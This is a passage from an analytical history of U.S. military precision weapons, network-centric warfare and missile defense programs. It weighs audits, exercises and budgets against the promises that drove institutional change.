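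Despite that record, the Air Force did not make laser-guided bombs central to its plans after the war, though it went on improving them. General John Vogt had relied on them in 1972 as commander of the air campaign over North Vietnam, and by 1975 he commanded the American air forces in Europe. He told an interviewer that lasers "simply aren't the answer" there, because Europe had either darkness or extremely bad weather for nine months of the year. During the eleven days of heavy bombing in December 1972, he said, the weather had allowed their use for only one eight-hour period.

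Vogt had a point, as the Gulf War would show. But Watts thinks bad weather should have led the Air Force to look for other kinds of guidance, and that the service was slow to do so for cultural reasons. Pilots had earned their standing by dropping unguided bombs well, and a bomb that corrected its own course made that skill less valuable. Generals preferred buying aircraft to buying munitions. The Air Force and Navy successfully tested cheap inertial kits in the late 1980s, then ignored them until after the Gulf War.

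The F-16 fighter gave the doubters a better argument. Its computer showed the pilot where a bomb would land, and results on practice ranges were so good that many officers thought a smart aircraft with dumb bombs would do nearly as well as guided weapons for less money. But accuracy fell with altitude. If the system is off by 5 feet for every 1,000 feet of distance to the target, a bomb released in a 45-degree dive from 3,500 feet misses by about 25 feet, which is close enough to damage many targets. Over Iraq, pilots commonly released bombs from 18,000 feet because of the guns below, and from that height the same error produces a miss of 127 feet even without wind.

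### The audit of the 1991 air campaign

In the Gulf War, planners including Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula built the air campaign around laser-guided bombs. Television viewers saw bombs go down airshafts. In May 1991, the Secretary of the Air Force said that hitting a target the size of an aircraft shelter could take 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 300 in Vietnam, and that an F-117 stealth fighter could now do it with one.

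The most thorough check on such claims is *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the declassified version of a 1996 study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programs for Congress. GAO combined an Air Force database of what each aircraft had dropped on each target with the Defense Intelligence Agency's wartime damage assessments, and interviewed more than 100 pilots and planners. It counted a strike campaign against a target as fully successful if the last assessment showed that the campaign had met its objective and no further attack was necessary.

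Damage assessments existed for only 357 of 862 strategic targets, and several types of aircraft had often bombed the same target before anyone assessed it. In most cases, GAO therefore could not determine which aircraft or bomb had done the damage, and it admitted that it could not reliably rank the aircraft or bombs.

The auditors had better evidence for the F-117, because the aircraft's own wing had kept a record of every bomb. The Pentagon had told Congress that 80 percent of the bombs hit. The auditors found that about a third of the 1,677 recorded hits either had no video to support them or conflicted with other information. In 96 cases there was no video at all. Other recorded hits included a dud and a bomb that had landed on the wrong bunker. Peacetime rules had treated anything more than 3 feet from the aim point as a gross error, but during the war the wing's officers counted a hit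 if they thought the bomb had probably hurt the enemy. One recorded hit had landed 540 feet away, though half of the hits with a recorded miss distance were within about 16 feet.

Rejecting every doubtful hit lowers the rate to 55 percent, so GAO put the true figure between 55 and 80 percent. GAO then adjusted for the quarter of planned strikes on which crews could not drop anything, mostly because of weather. Multiplying the 75 percent that went ahead by 55 and by 80 percent gives the range of 41 to 60 percent that GAO put at the front of its report.

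Comparing this range directly with the Pentagon's 80 percent is misleading, because the Pentagon's figure was the share of dropped bombs that hit, while GAO's was the chance that a planned strike would hit. Planners need GAO's figure. If strikes succeeded or failed independently, it would take three to five of them to give a 90 percent chance of a hit, although the CEP alone suggests that one would be enough. In practice, strikes are not independent, because a single bank of cloud can cancel all of a night's strikes.

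The auditors also examined 20 targets, such as bunkers and bridges, that had been attacked with the most advanced laser-guided bombs. Each received at least two bombs, and the average was four. The slogan therefore didn't describe what crews did, but these figures don't show that four bombs were necessary. At one Iraqi airfield, aircraft put at least seven bombs into a bunker that the third and fourth had already wrecked, because nobody had passed on what the video showed.

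Poor damage assessment wasted bombs in this way throughout the campaign. The sensors were also less capable than manufacturers had claimed. Cloud, smoke, dust and humidity interfered with the infrared and laser equipment. Pilots at high altitude often couldn't tell a tank from a truck, or whether an earlier attack had destroyed the target. These problems arose even though the region suits bombing. The cloud base over Baghdad is at or below 3,000 feet about 9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent at Osan in South Korea and 64 percent at St. Petersburg.

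Accuracy didn't help the Americans when they didn't know what to aim at. They attacked fewer than 15 percent of Iraq's nuclear-related sites because they had not identified the rest, and they had no confirmed kill of a mobile Scud missile launcher. Some planners had hoped that bombing alone would make Iraq leave Kuwait, but after 38 days the coalition still sent in ground forces. These finished the war in 100 hours with very few American casualties, and GAO called it perhaps the most successful American war of the century. The promise of a quick victory with few casualties came closest to the truth in this war, which the coalition fought for a limited aim against an army in open desert.

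### What the defenders answered

In its comments on the draft, the Pentagon accepted that the new figure for the F-117 "corrects exaggerated information", but argued that having two of every five bombs on target was still a "quantum leap" over anything unguided bombs could do. This understated the bombs' accuracy, because the 41 percent figure includes strikes in which crews dropped no bombs. Of the bombs they did drop, at least 55 percent hit.

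Other defenders attacked GAO's method. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996) was a reply from the Air Force Association, a private group that supports the service, to the short summary GAO had published that July. It quoted Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, who complained that GAO had divided credit for a destroyed target evenly among all the strikes between two damage assessments. An F-117 that attacked on the first night, against intact defenses, counted the same as an aircraft that came weeks later. The magazine added that F-117s flew 2 percent of combat sorties but attacked more than 40 percent of strategic targets. It put the average at 2.2 guided weapons per target destroyed, and argued that this was hardly a failure compared with the thousands of bombs per target in the Second World War.

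When the fuller version came out in 1997, Frederick Frostic, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, called the analysis simplistic for the same reason. He said the complex weapons had faced the toughest defenses, so they couldn't be compared with older ones. The Associated Press's *Study Finds Flaws In Costly Weapons* carried his rebuttal and the claim that a bridge or similar target had needed "between four and 10" bombs. GAO had found a minimum of two and an average of four, so the published range exaggerated the correction.

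Kaminski and Frostic were right about the comparison between cheap and expensive aircraft. GAO's own account of its data supports them, so its finding that price had no clear link to performance is weak. Their objection does not apply to the F-117's hit rate, which came from the wing's own records and did not depend on dividing credit among aircraft. The audit shows that the F-117 was very accurate, but less accurate than its backers had claimed.

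### What the Air Force changed

After 1991, planners began to ask how many targets one sortie could destroy, rather than how many sorties it would take to destroy one target. Watts regards this as a turning point for the Air Force, because until then only planners for nuclear bombers had worked that way. Crew training also shifted from attacks at very low level to bombing from medium altitude, out of reach of most guns.

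During the war 229 American aircraft could deliver laser-guided bombs, and by 1996 the Air Force was fitting enough equipment to bring its own total to about 500. GAO counted 33 types of guided munition that the services had bought or were buying, more than 300,000 weapons in all, at a cost of over $58 billion. The Pentagon's 1993 force review had cited the performance of laser-guided bombs and stealth aircraft in the war as a reason for its choices, but GAO thought the plans needed more justification. Guided munitions made up only 8 percent of the munitions used in 1991 but 84 percent of their cost, and the same campaign would have been difficult without the unguided 92 percent.

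Later campaigns supported the Air Force's position. The table takes its counts of guided weapons from *Six Decades of Guided Munitions* (Watts 2006), a set of briefing slides. The shares are rounded because tallies of unguided bombs differ.

| Campaign | Days | Guided weapons | Per day | Share of all munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 43 | 17,162 | 399 | 8% |
| Serbia, 1999 | 78 | 6,708 | 86 | about 30% |
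| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | 176 | 12,001 | 68 | about 60% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | 17,799 | 593 | about two-thirds |

The number of guided weapons used in the two wars with Iraq was almost the same. They made up a larger share of the total in the second war because the United States dropped far fewer unguided bombs, as one would expect if accuracy was replacing mass.

These changes are mostly capability-driven. The weapon had worked since 1968 and the reorganization followed in the 1990s, so here the technology clearly came first. The part that worked would also have justified most of the spending, since even GAO's lowest figure for the F-117 was far beyond what unguided bombs could do. But the delay shows that a working weapon isn't enough to change an institution. The evidence from 1972 was about as good as that from 1991, but the later war also had a new generation of planners, enough equipment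 to use the bombs in quantity, and a widely watched victory.

The JDAM was a direct response to the limitation Vogt had described. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Air Force leaders decided before the Gulf War was over that they needed a weapon that was accurate in any weather. Accuracy also affected which wars governments would fight. After the 1999 campaign, the magazine argued that NATO would probably not have attempted it unless its leaders had believed that bombing could spare civilians. This is a supporter's judgment and hard to test, but it is plausible for an alliance of nineteen governments, several of them reluctant.

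### From hitting targets to predicting effects

Once crews could reliably hit the targets they were given, planners thought more carefully about which targets to choose. In June 1972 American aircraft destroyed the three generators of a North Vietnamese power station with laser-guided bombs and left the dam beneath them standing. Planners had worked out which parts of the plant mattered, and the bombs were accurate enough to hit only those parts. Effects-based operations made this approach a doctrine, under which commanders should start from the effect they want on the enemy and work backward to the fewest actions that will produce it. Deptula, by then a general, wrote in 2001 that stealth, guided bombs and effects-based planning together allowed an air force to attack across a whole country at once, instead of working through its defenses in stages.

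In its narrow form this is sound engineering, since a planner can find out which transformer supplies a radar station. But in the early 2000s, U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed concepts and training for all the services, stretched the idea into a method for modeling an enemy's political, economic and social systems and forecasting how they would respond. The accuracy of guided bombs did not support that ambition, because the ability to hit a target does not help predict how a government will react to losing its electricity.

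General James Mattis took over the command in 2007, and in August 2008 he told his staff to stop using the terms and concepts of effects-based operations in training and doctrine. He argued that the approach assumed war was more predictable than it is, and he cited Israel's disappointing 2006 campaign in Lebanon as a warning. The Air Force kept a milder version in its own doctrine. Effects-based operations, which had grown out of a promise about the consequences of strikes, lasted less than a decade as joint policy, but the bombs, the aircraft equipment and the habit of counting targets per sortie remained.

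### Opponents, jammers and stocks

Andrew Marshall and others expected in the early 1990s that rival powers would build precision-strike forces of their own, as Soviet theorists had predicted. Two decades later, Watts found that the United States still had a near monopoly on long-range precision strike, which needs satellites and other sensors to find distant targets in time. In his 2007 history, he had argued that this monopoly unintentionally left opponents who could not match American forces in open battle with two main options: to acquire nuclear weapons or to fight as insurgents and terrorists.

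The argument fits Iraq after 2003, where insurgents fought in cities and gave aircraft few targets. It explains less well why adversaries first turned to nuclear weapons and guerrilla warfare. Iraq had a nuclear program before the Gulf War, and guerrillas in Vietnam avoided American firepower when most of it was unguided. Precision strike probably made both options more attractive.

An adversary can counter precision weapons more cheaply by interfering with their guidance. GPS signals are very faint at ground level, and a transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. GAO noted in 1997 that some experts worried about such interference, and that replacing the Tomahawk cruise missile's older navigation with GPS might fix one weakness but create another. Iraq had hardly tried to jam anything in 1991, so the war provided no evidence either way.

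Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a research organization, told Congress in March 2024 that the Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukrainian gunners first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian jammers had adapted, the figure was 6 percent. The formula shows why the loss is so steep. Without GPS, the JDAM relies on its inertial sensors alone, and the Air Force rates its CEP at up to 30 meters. At 30 meters, the chance of hitting the target with a 10-meter radius drops from near certainty to about 7 percent, and a commander needs 30 bombs instead of one.

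Accuracy lost to jamming can be regained. In March 2025 the United States was preparing to send Ukraine more rocket-launched glide bombs, which engineers had modified after earlier ones performed badly against Russian jamming. That year both armies were also flying large numbers of drones controlled through a trailing optical fiber, which have no radio link to jam. German engineers had steered an experimental missile by wire in the Second World War. Each side in such a war has to keep adapting its weapons to keep them accurate, and a CEP measured on a test range is no longer a reliable guide once the enemy has studied the weapon.

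Supply is the other limit, and it appeared as soon as the satellite-guided bomb, the JDAM, did. In 1999 planners wanted so many JDAMs that the Air Force quickly used up its stock. Since then the cheap bombs have been easier to replace than the long-range missiles. At the prices in Watts's slides, 250 JDAMs a day for 30 days would cost about $180 million, and the same number of Tomahawks would cost $14.7 billion. An air force can drop the cheaper weapon only if its aircraft can get near the target. Against strong air defenses it has to start with the expensive ones, which it owns in the smallest numbers. In July 2025 the Pentagon briefly held back guided artillery rockets and other munitions on their way to Ukraine because officials worried about how many the United States had left.

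## Network-centric warfare: doctrine written before the evidence

By the late 1990s American forces had accurate weapons and many separate systems for finding targets. Some officers had concluded that the connections between those systems mattered more than any one ship or aircraft, a view that became the theory of network-centric warfare. Its backers had a very good result from small air battles. The Pentagon then set up an office to promote the theory, and the Army designed a brigade around similar ideas, before anyone had tested them in a force of that size.

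### From a network to combat power

In *Network Centric Warfare*, Cebrowski and Garstka (1998) argued that the armed forces should organize themselves around the network that joins their ships, aircraft and tanks, rather than around the ships, aircraft and tanks themselves. They pointed to companies such as Wal-Mart, which had beaten its competitors partly by sending sales data from its tills straight to its suppliers. They expected networked forces to gain a similar advantage in war.

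Suppose a frigate's radar picks up an aircraft flying low toward a group of ships. On a network, the contact appears at once on the screens of the other ships and the fighters overhead, giving every crew better information than its own sensors could. Because the crews see the same picture, they should understand the threat in the same way, which the theory calls shared awareness. The nearest fighter turns to intercept, and the others cover the gap it leaves, without waiting for an admiral's orders. This is self-synchronization, in which units that know the situation and the commander's aim organize themselves. Such a force should act faster than the enemy can respond, and so have more combat power than the same ships and aircraft fighting separately.

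Only the sharing of information is mainly an engineering problem. Two captains can look at the same screen and disagree about what the enemy intends, and an admiral who can see every ship may be tempted to direct them all personally. The argument also depends on every step working. If each of the four steps from the network to combat power independently had an 80 percent chance of success, the whole chain would have only about a 41 percent chance. Supporters knew that people mattered. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*, an article in favor of the theory, describes it as about "human and organisational behaviour" and not narrowly about technology.

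The claim about consequences was much bolder. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Marine Colonel T. X. Hammes wrote that Cebrowski and Garstka predicted the side with the network would totally dominate the battlefield and leave its overmatched enemies no choice but to submit. This is a hostile summary, and Hammes objected to their applying business studies to war. But he was right that the two differ, since business rivals don't usually try to destroy each other's computers, whereas an enemy in war would.

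### Counting links

Cebrowski and Garstka also appealed to Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its users. They cited it to explain the power of networked computing and applied the same reasoning to combat.

The law rests on a count of possible connections. In a network of n members, each can link to n − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting every link twice:

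links = n(n − 1) / 2

A network of 10 members has 45 possible links, and a network of 100 members has 4,950, which is 110 times as many.

That arithmetic is correct, but it counts links that could exist, and military value depends on what passes along them. A tank crew gains a lot from a link to the drone overhead and almost nothing from a link to a supply clerk 300 miles away. A brigade of 3,000 people contains about 4.5 million possible pairs, nearly all of whom will never have anything urgent to tell each other. More links also mean more messages for somebody to read, and every extra radio is one more that an enemy can locate or break into. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and two colleagues argued in 2006 that even commercial networks grow in value more slowly, in proportion to n log n. By their rule, going from 10 members to 100 multiplies the value by 20 instead of about 100, though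 nobody has established either rule for combat.

### The Link 16 trials

The best evidence for the theory came from fighter pilots using Link 16, a jam-resistant radio network that shows on each plane's cockpit screens what the other planes' radars detect. The network divides each second into 128 time slots, each long enough to describe the position and movement of one aircraft.

In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had Link 16 with F-15s that had only voice radio. Both groups fought the same kinds of opponent in mock battles ranging from two fighters against two to eight against sixteen, with a radar plane directing the F-15s. The Air Force measured the kill ratio, the number of enemy aircraft destroyed for each F-15 lost.

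| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Link 16 ratio ÷ voice ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.62 | 162% |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.60 | 160% |

To destroy 100 enemy aircraft by day, the pilots with voice radio would have lost about 32 of their own, and those with Link 16 about 12.

Later accounts describe this result in different ways, so it can look like several results. Garstka's *Network-Centric Warfare Offers Warfighting Advantage*, an article for AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, reported a rise of more than 150 percent. *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005), by the nonprofit research organization RAND, reported both a "two-and-a-half times improvement" and an increase of 160 percent. These figures agree, since a quantity that rises by 150 percent becomes two and a half times as large. RAND was analyzing the Air Force's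 results and flew no trials of its own.

Supporters usually mention that the trials involved more than 12,000 sorties. But a sortie is one flight by one aircraft, and a single mock battle could include two dozen of them. Garstka put the number of battles in the hundreds. That is still a large trial by military standards, and the improvement is far too big to dismiss.

A British squadron had a similar experience at about the same time. According to Garstka, the best Royal Air Force pilots in Tornado fighters had never done better than a draw against American F-15Cs. With Link 16 and new tactics, they won by about four to one against F-15Cs that had only voice radio.

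### Why the pilots won

The Air Force knew that Link 16 helped but not why. The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which Cebrowski then directed, and another Pentagon office asked RAND to test whether the theory explained the result. Garstka monitored the project, and RAND thanked him for his "significant personal contributions". The test was therefore not independent, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong.

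The RAND researchers modeled the opening of a battle between four F-15s and four enemy fighters, with the radar plane as a ninth aircraft. Over voice radio, a controller could describe about three aircraft every ten seconds, so describing all nine took about half a minute. The researchers treated a position more than ten seconds old as useless, because a jet at 900 kilometers an hour flies two and a half kilometers in that time. Pilots relying on voice had to listen, picture each aircraft in three dimensions and keep updating the picture in their heads, while pilots with Link 16 could see it on a screen.

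Pilots told RAND that they used the time they saved to fight differently. A wingman, who normally guarded the leader against surprise, could also attack. Fighters could turn toward an enemy before their own radar had found it. In one tactic, an F-15 chased an opponent toward other F-15s waiting with their radars off. Each pilot knew where the others were without anyone speaking, which is close to what Cebrowski and Garstka meant by self-synchronization.

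RAND scored each step in the theory from 0 to 1. For the quality of each pilot's information, the voice group scored 0.40 and the Link 16 group 0.91. These scores came from the known performance of the radios and are fairly solid. For decisions, the groups scored 0.2 and 1.0. RAND based these scores on its own judgment of whether pilots knew enough to carry out the new tactics, giving full marks if they did, and not on any record of what pilots decided. For effectiveness, RAND set the Link 16 score at 1.0 and divided the two kill ratios to get 0.38 for voice. The effectiveness scores therefore restate the trial result and can't confirm it.

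The researchers acknowledged most of this. They wrote that their analysis was not fully conclusive because they lacked data, although they also wrote in their final chapter that it had "validated" the theory's overall conclusions for air combat. They had a convincing explanation, supported by interviews with a few pilots, of why a data link helps in this kind of fight.

### From nine aircraft to a ground war

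Air combat is about the easiest case for a network. A radar plane can detect nearly everything in the sky, and RAND's example required tracking only the presence, allegiance, position and speed of nine objects. On the ground there may be thousands of people and vehicles, many of them under trees or inside buildings, and hills block radio signals. A man with a shovel may be farming or burying a bomb, and a data link can't establish which. The opponents in the Air Force trials also had the same capability throughout, whereas a real enemy would look for ways to jam the network or avoid its sensors. RAND recommended studying more complex missions, and noted that peacekeeping and similar operations lack the clarity of air-to-air combat.

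Garstka did have some evidence from the ground. In a 2001 exercise in the California desert, the Army's 4th Infantry Division fought with digital links to its own vehicles and to aircraft. At night, a radar plane detected a column of enemy armor, a drone identified it, and networked F-16s and A-10s attacked it. By one assessment, the first wave put two battalions out of action. Organizers had to restart that phase so that the ground troops could practice. The exercise is a better guide to land warfare than a dogfight, but aircraft still did the decisive damage, and they did it against tanks in open desert.

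The invasion of Iraq two years later gave a less flattering example. In April 2003 Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion seized a bridge over the Euphrates southwest of Baghdad. Marcone had been told that one Iraqi brigade was approaching, but three attacked that night. Higher headquarters had far better sensors and connections than frontline units, which were often moving too fast to receive its information. The battalion held the bridge because it had well-armored tanks and well-trained crews.

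By then the theory was already official. Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld had set up the Office of Force Transformation in October 2001, and the Pentagon had sent Congress a report on the theory's claims that year. In January 2005 the office published a booklet, *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, in which Cebrowski called progress in Afghanistan and Iraq "most encouraging". A guide on the Army War College's website, *Network Centric Warfare*, quotes the booklet as offering answers about an "emerging theory of war". The RAND study of why Link 16 worked, which explained the theory's best evidence, also came out in 2005, about four years after Rumsfeld set up the office it was meant to support.

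### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command, which was also promoting effects-based operations, made an early attempt to test these ideas on a large scale in an exercise called Millennium Challenge. It cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people, some live troops and the rest working in computer simulations. The American side, Blue, was to use its superior information and connections to defeat a Persian Gulf adversary quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the adversary, Red.

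Van Riper gave Blue's sensors little to detect. He sent orders by motorcycle courier and hid signals in the call to prayer. When Blue demanded his surrender, he assumed an attack was coming and struck first with a mass of cruise missiles and a swarm of small boats. The simulation recorded 16 American ships sunk, including an aircraft carrier. In a real war, roughly 20,000 people might have died.

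The controllers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They told Red to switch on its air-defense radars, exposing them to attack by Blue, and forbade it to shoot at aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper stopped commanding Red partway through and complained that the exercise had become scripted for Blue to win. He feared that American forces would rely on concepts nobody had properly tested.

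The command's leaders denied rigging the exercise. Thousands of live troops had been waiting for their part, and ending it after a few days would have wasted their time. Officials also said that the simulation had put the ships unrealistically close to shore and handled their defenses badly, which partly explained the sinkings. These points are reasonable, and restarting an exercise is ordinary practice. The organizers in California had done it after the networked side won too easily. But the command later acknowledged in its own report that controllers had constrained Red until the outcome was scripted. After that, a Blue victory could not count as evidence for the concepts, although the exercise could still train staffs and expose faults in equipment. Red's early success suggests that superior sensors lose much of their value against an enemy who avoids transmitting, though it doesn't prove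 that a networked fleet would lose.

### Armor traded for information

The Army was making a similar mistake with its own wargames. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army requested after the program was canceled, found that the early games were meant to identify problems but that officers came to treat them as confirmation that the new concepts worked.

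Future Combat Systems was the largest acquisition program the Army had ever planned. It was to equip a whole brigade at once with 18 kinds of manned vehicle, drone, robot, sensor and munition, all joined by a wireless network. The Army had found in the 1990s that its heavy units took too long to reach a crisis, and it wanted to be able to send a brigade anywhere in 96 hours. It therefore required the new vehicles to fit in a C-130, a medium-sized transport plane, which limited them to about 19 tons, compared with around 70 for an Abrams tank.

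A 19-ton vehicle can't carry a tank's armor, so the designers proposed to protect the crew with information. Sensors and networks would let soldiers "see first, decide first, act first", and so destroy an enemy before he could shoot. This applied the network-centric argument directly, but while the F-15s in the air trials had gained a data link without giving anything up, the Army planned to trade armor its soldiers relied on for a network that did not yet exist.

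RAND found that the two most important requirements, fitting in a C-130 and having tactical intelligence in real time, had the weakest technical basis. In 2001 the Army had halved the time for developing its concepts and requirements. The program passed its main development review in 2003 before engineers had analyzed most of the requirements. As the designs grew heavier, the Army kept the official 19-ton limit by relaxing other requirements. Some officials had never thought the C-130 requirement was realistic and saw it as a way to force designers to save weight.

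The network fell behind as well. The radios lacked the bandwidth for the planned data exchange, and officials repeatedly scaled back the requirements for combining reports from many sensors into one picture. That slowed the path from sensor to weapon on which the crews' safety depended. The brigade also relied at times on more than a hundred other programs, including two for new radios and communications networks. For several years the managers of those two programs did not let their engineers talk to colleagues on Future Combat Systems, because they worried that word of technical trouble would spread. By 2009 the Army had explored fewer than half of the connections it needed with outside programs.

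Meanwhile, insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan were burying bombs in roads. Lightly protected vehicles whose crews relied on seeing threats first were vulnerable to bombs that nobody had detected. The Army eventually ordered V-shaped hulls, which deflect blasts from below, but it did so outside the formal requirements process. Its official threat assessments still did not rank roadside bombs first. RAND concluded that no tactical intelligence then achievable could replace physical protection.

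In April 2009 Secretary of Defense Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the Future Combat Systems vehicles, partly because a design that made up for thin armor with better information did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. The rest of the program soon broke up into smaller projects. The Army had spent roughly $18 billion to $20 billion, depending on what one counts, and had not fielded a complete brigade.

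### Does a failed program refute the theory?

Defenders of network-centric warfare reply that the Army's mismanagement of one project is weak evidence about whether networks help in combat. RAND gave them some support when it judged the Army's intent in creating the program "largely correct" and blamed the execution. By 2009 most of the program's 44 critical technologies had reached the stage of a prototype working in realistic conditions, so several may just have needed more time. Many causes of the failure, such as the rushed schedule and a contract that paid fees for holding program events instead of for performance, could have ruined a program based on any theory.

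Supporters of network-centric warfare can also point to successes. The Lexington Institute's *The Challenge and Promise of Network-Centric Warfare* admits that they had used "sometimes grandiose language", but adds that Afghanistan and Iraq had given the theory a track record. In Afghanistan in 2001, special forces on the ground sent precise target positions to aircraft. Garstka noted that the equipment was mostly old and that the gain came from connecting it.

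This reply works for the modest version of the theory, in which forces that share data well usually beat similar forces that don't. It is much less convincing for the version the Army adopted. Replacing armor with information was a central design decision of the program, and it failed against roadside bombs for reasons that better management would not have removed. Supporters also can't fairly count a good exercise as evidence for the theory while blaming every bad result on execution, because then no result could count against it.

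The two versions led to different kinds of institutional change. The spread of Link 16 through American and allied forces was capability-driven, because air forces had seen it work before buying it in quantity. The Office of Force Transformation and the design of the new brigade were mostly promise-driven. The office closed in 2006, a year after Cebrowski's death, but its vocabulary had already spread abroad. Garstka listed Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands as users of the American term, while Britain used "network-enabled capability" and Singapore used "knowledge-based command and control". NATO wrote standards for joining its members' networks.

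### Every sensor, every shooter

In 2019 the Pentagon began an effort called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, later adding "Combined" to the name to include allies. Its original aim was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter" across land, sea, air, space and computer networks. This clearly resembles the 1998 article, but the planners also had practical reasons. Most units could not get enough data to find and attack large numbers of targets quickly, and the services kept buying systems that could not exchange data. Analysts in command centers still read data from one screen and typed it into another, which officials call the "swivel chair" method.

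In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, said the Pentagon had achieved a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2 (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). Fourteen months later, GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide investment or measure progress. Officials at several of the regional and specialized commands could not explain how their projects fitted in. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regarded the goal of linking every sensor to every shooter as unrealistic and unhelpful. By then the team in charge was describing the effort as not "primarily sensor-to-shooter". In October 2024 it had published a list of 12 functions that systems should perform, such as tracking targets persistently and sharing data with allies.

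Redefining a goal this way can be sensible, but it becomes harder to tell whether anyone has met the old one. GAO recommended setting up a framework, sharing lessons from experiments, and dealing with obstacles such as excessive secrecy. In July 2026 it still listed all three recommendations as open.

Some of the experiments had worked. U.S. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said that data-sharing tools from one series let it identify and act on ten times as many targets a day. An Army corps that had processed 55 targets a day in support of one operation told GAO that it might reach 5,000 with advanced artificial intelligence. If these figures are right, the gain in speed is large. But like the truck counts in Laos, they measure output and don't show how many of the targets are correct or worth attacking.

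Spending has grown faster than the means of judging it. The Pentagon requested more than $1.4 billion for the whole effort in fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2027 it requested more than $2 billion for one part alone, the software commanders use to see and direct a battle, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). That part received about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. The Pentagon plans to request more than $1.9 billion a year for it through 2031, for a total of at least $9.5 billion over the five years from 2027. Most of the 2027 money is for wider access to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that uses AI to combine data streams. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. Officials wrote that the money would turn "fragmented deployments", a fair description of the results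 after seven years of work, into a system for the whole force.

The Army has its own version, Next Generation Command and Control. *Pentagon budget 2027* (Munoz) put the service's request for this and a related network program at $3.7 billion for fiscal 2027. Defense Daily's *Army Details Request For Budget Line Consolidation In FY ‘27* reported that the Army has also merged about half of its command and control budget lines to move money more freely, and that it expects to equip two divisions with the full system.

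This effort is better designed than Future Combat Systems in at least one respect. The Army is buying largely commercial equipment and giving it to soldiers early. One division tested the system about once a month from August 2025 to March 2026, and developers changed it in response to soldiers' feedback. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) approved of that approach. But an Army evaluation of a test early in 2026 found that the communications links had worked but had not been pushed to their limits, and it left trials under simulated jamming and interruption for later events. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. In August 2026 GAO reported that the Army had identified about $3.3 billion in costs through fiscal 2026, but had no detailed schedule of which units would get the system each year and no estimate of its lifetime cost.

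## Missile defense: budgets and agencies that outlasted their first goal

The Pentagon closed its Office of Force Transformation after five years. But the organization it set up for missile defense in 1984 still operates, now under its third name, although officials revised its original goal within a few years. Institutional persistence means that an office, a budget line or a policy survives after officials have dropped or revised its first goal. This can be sensible, because an old office may suit a new danger, but it can also happen simply because giving an office a new goal is easier than closing it.

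### How the goal shrank and grew

In March 1983, Reagan called for making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." That meant stopping practically every missile, because the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and one could destroy a city. The Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, formally started in January 1984, according to Bateman's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (2023).

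By late 1986 the Pentagon was planning a first phase with a more modest purpose. Interceptors housed in orbiting "garages" would destroy some Soviet missiles as they rose, enough to leave Soviet planners unsure whether an attack would succeed. The plan was meant to strengthen deterrence, which Reagan had hoped to replace.

As the Cold War ended, supporters of missile defense turned to the danger of an accidental launch or a small attack by a hostile state. President George H. W. Bush's 1991 plan, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, was meant to stop up to about 200 warheads. Two years later the Clinton administration cut funding for space-based weapons and concentrated on land-based interceptors. In 2002 President George W. Bush ordered a national missile defense meant to stop a few missiles from North Korea, Iran or Iraq.

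The goal grew again in 2016, when Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the attacks that American defenses should be able to meet. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield against missiles of every kind from any adversary, including Russia and China, and soon named it Golden Dome. No test in those years had shown that the existing interceptors could stop more than a few missiles.

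The organizations and their funding changed much less than the goal:

| Years | Main goal | Organization | Yearly funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–93 | At first, making nuclear weapons obsolete; by the end, stopping limited strikes | Strategic Defense Initiative Organization | about $3 billion |
| 1994–2001 | Protecting troops abroad and preparing a limited national defense | Ballistic Missile Defense Organization | about $3.5 billion |
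| 2002–24 | Stopping a few missiles from a country such as North Korea | Missile Defense Agency | about $8 billion, later $10 billion or more |
| From 2025 | Stopping any missile from any adversary | Missile Defense Agency and a Golden Dome office | about $25 billion extra from one law in 2025 |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation. The real increase up to 2024 is much smaller, because $3 billion in the late 1980s bought about as much as $8 billion does now. But the funding survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, which Reagan had created the program to defend against. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, estimate that the United States has spent more than $500 billion, in 2025 dollars, on missile defense over seven decades.

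### Leaving the treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only limited defenses against long-range missiles. It was meant to keep each side from building more missiles to overwhelm the other's defenses. It banned nationwide defenses, as well as testing or deploying interceptors in space.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. By December 2001, prototype interceptors had hit their targets in three of five tests. These results were encouraging, but the first interceptors did not go into their silos in Alaska until 2004. A working defense therefore can't have caused the withdrawal, which was driven mostly by the promise of one.

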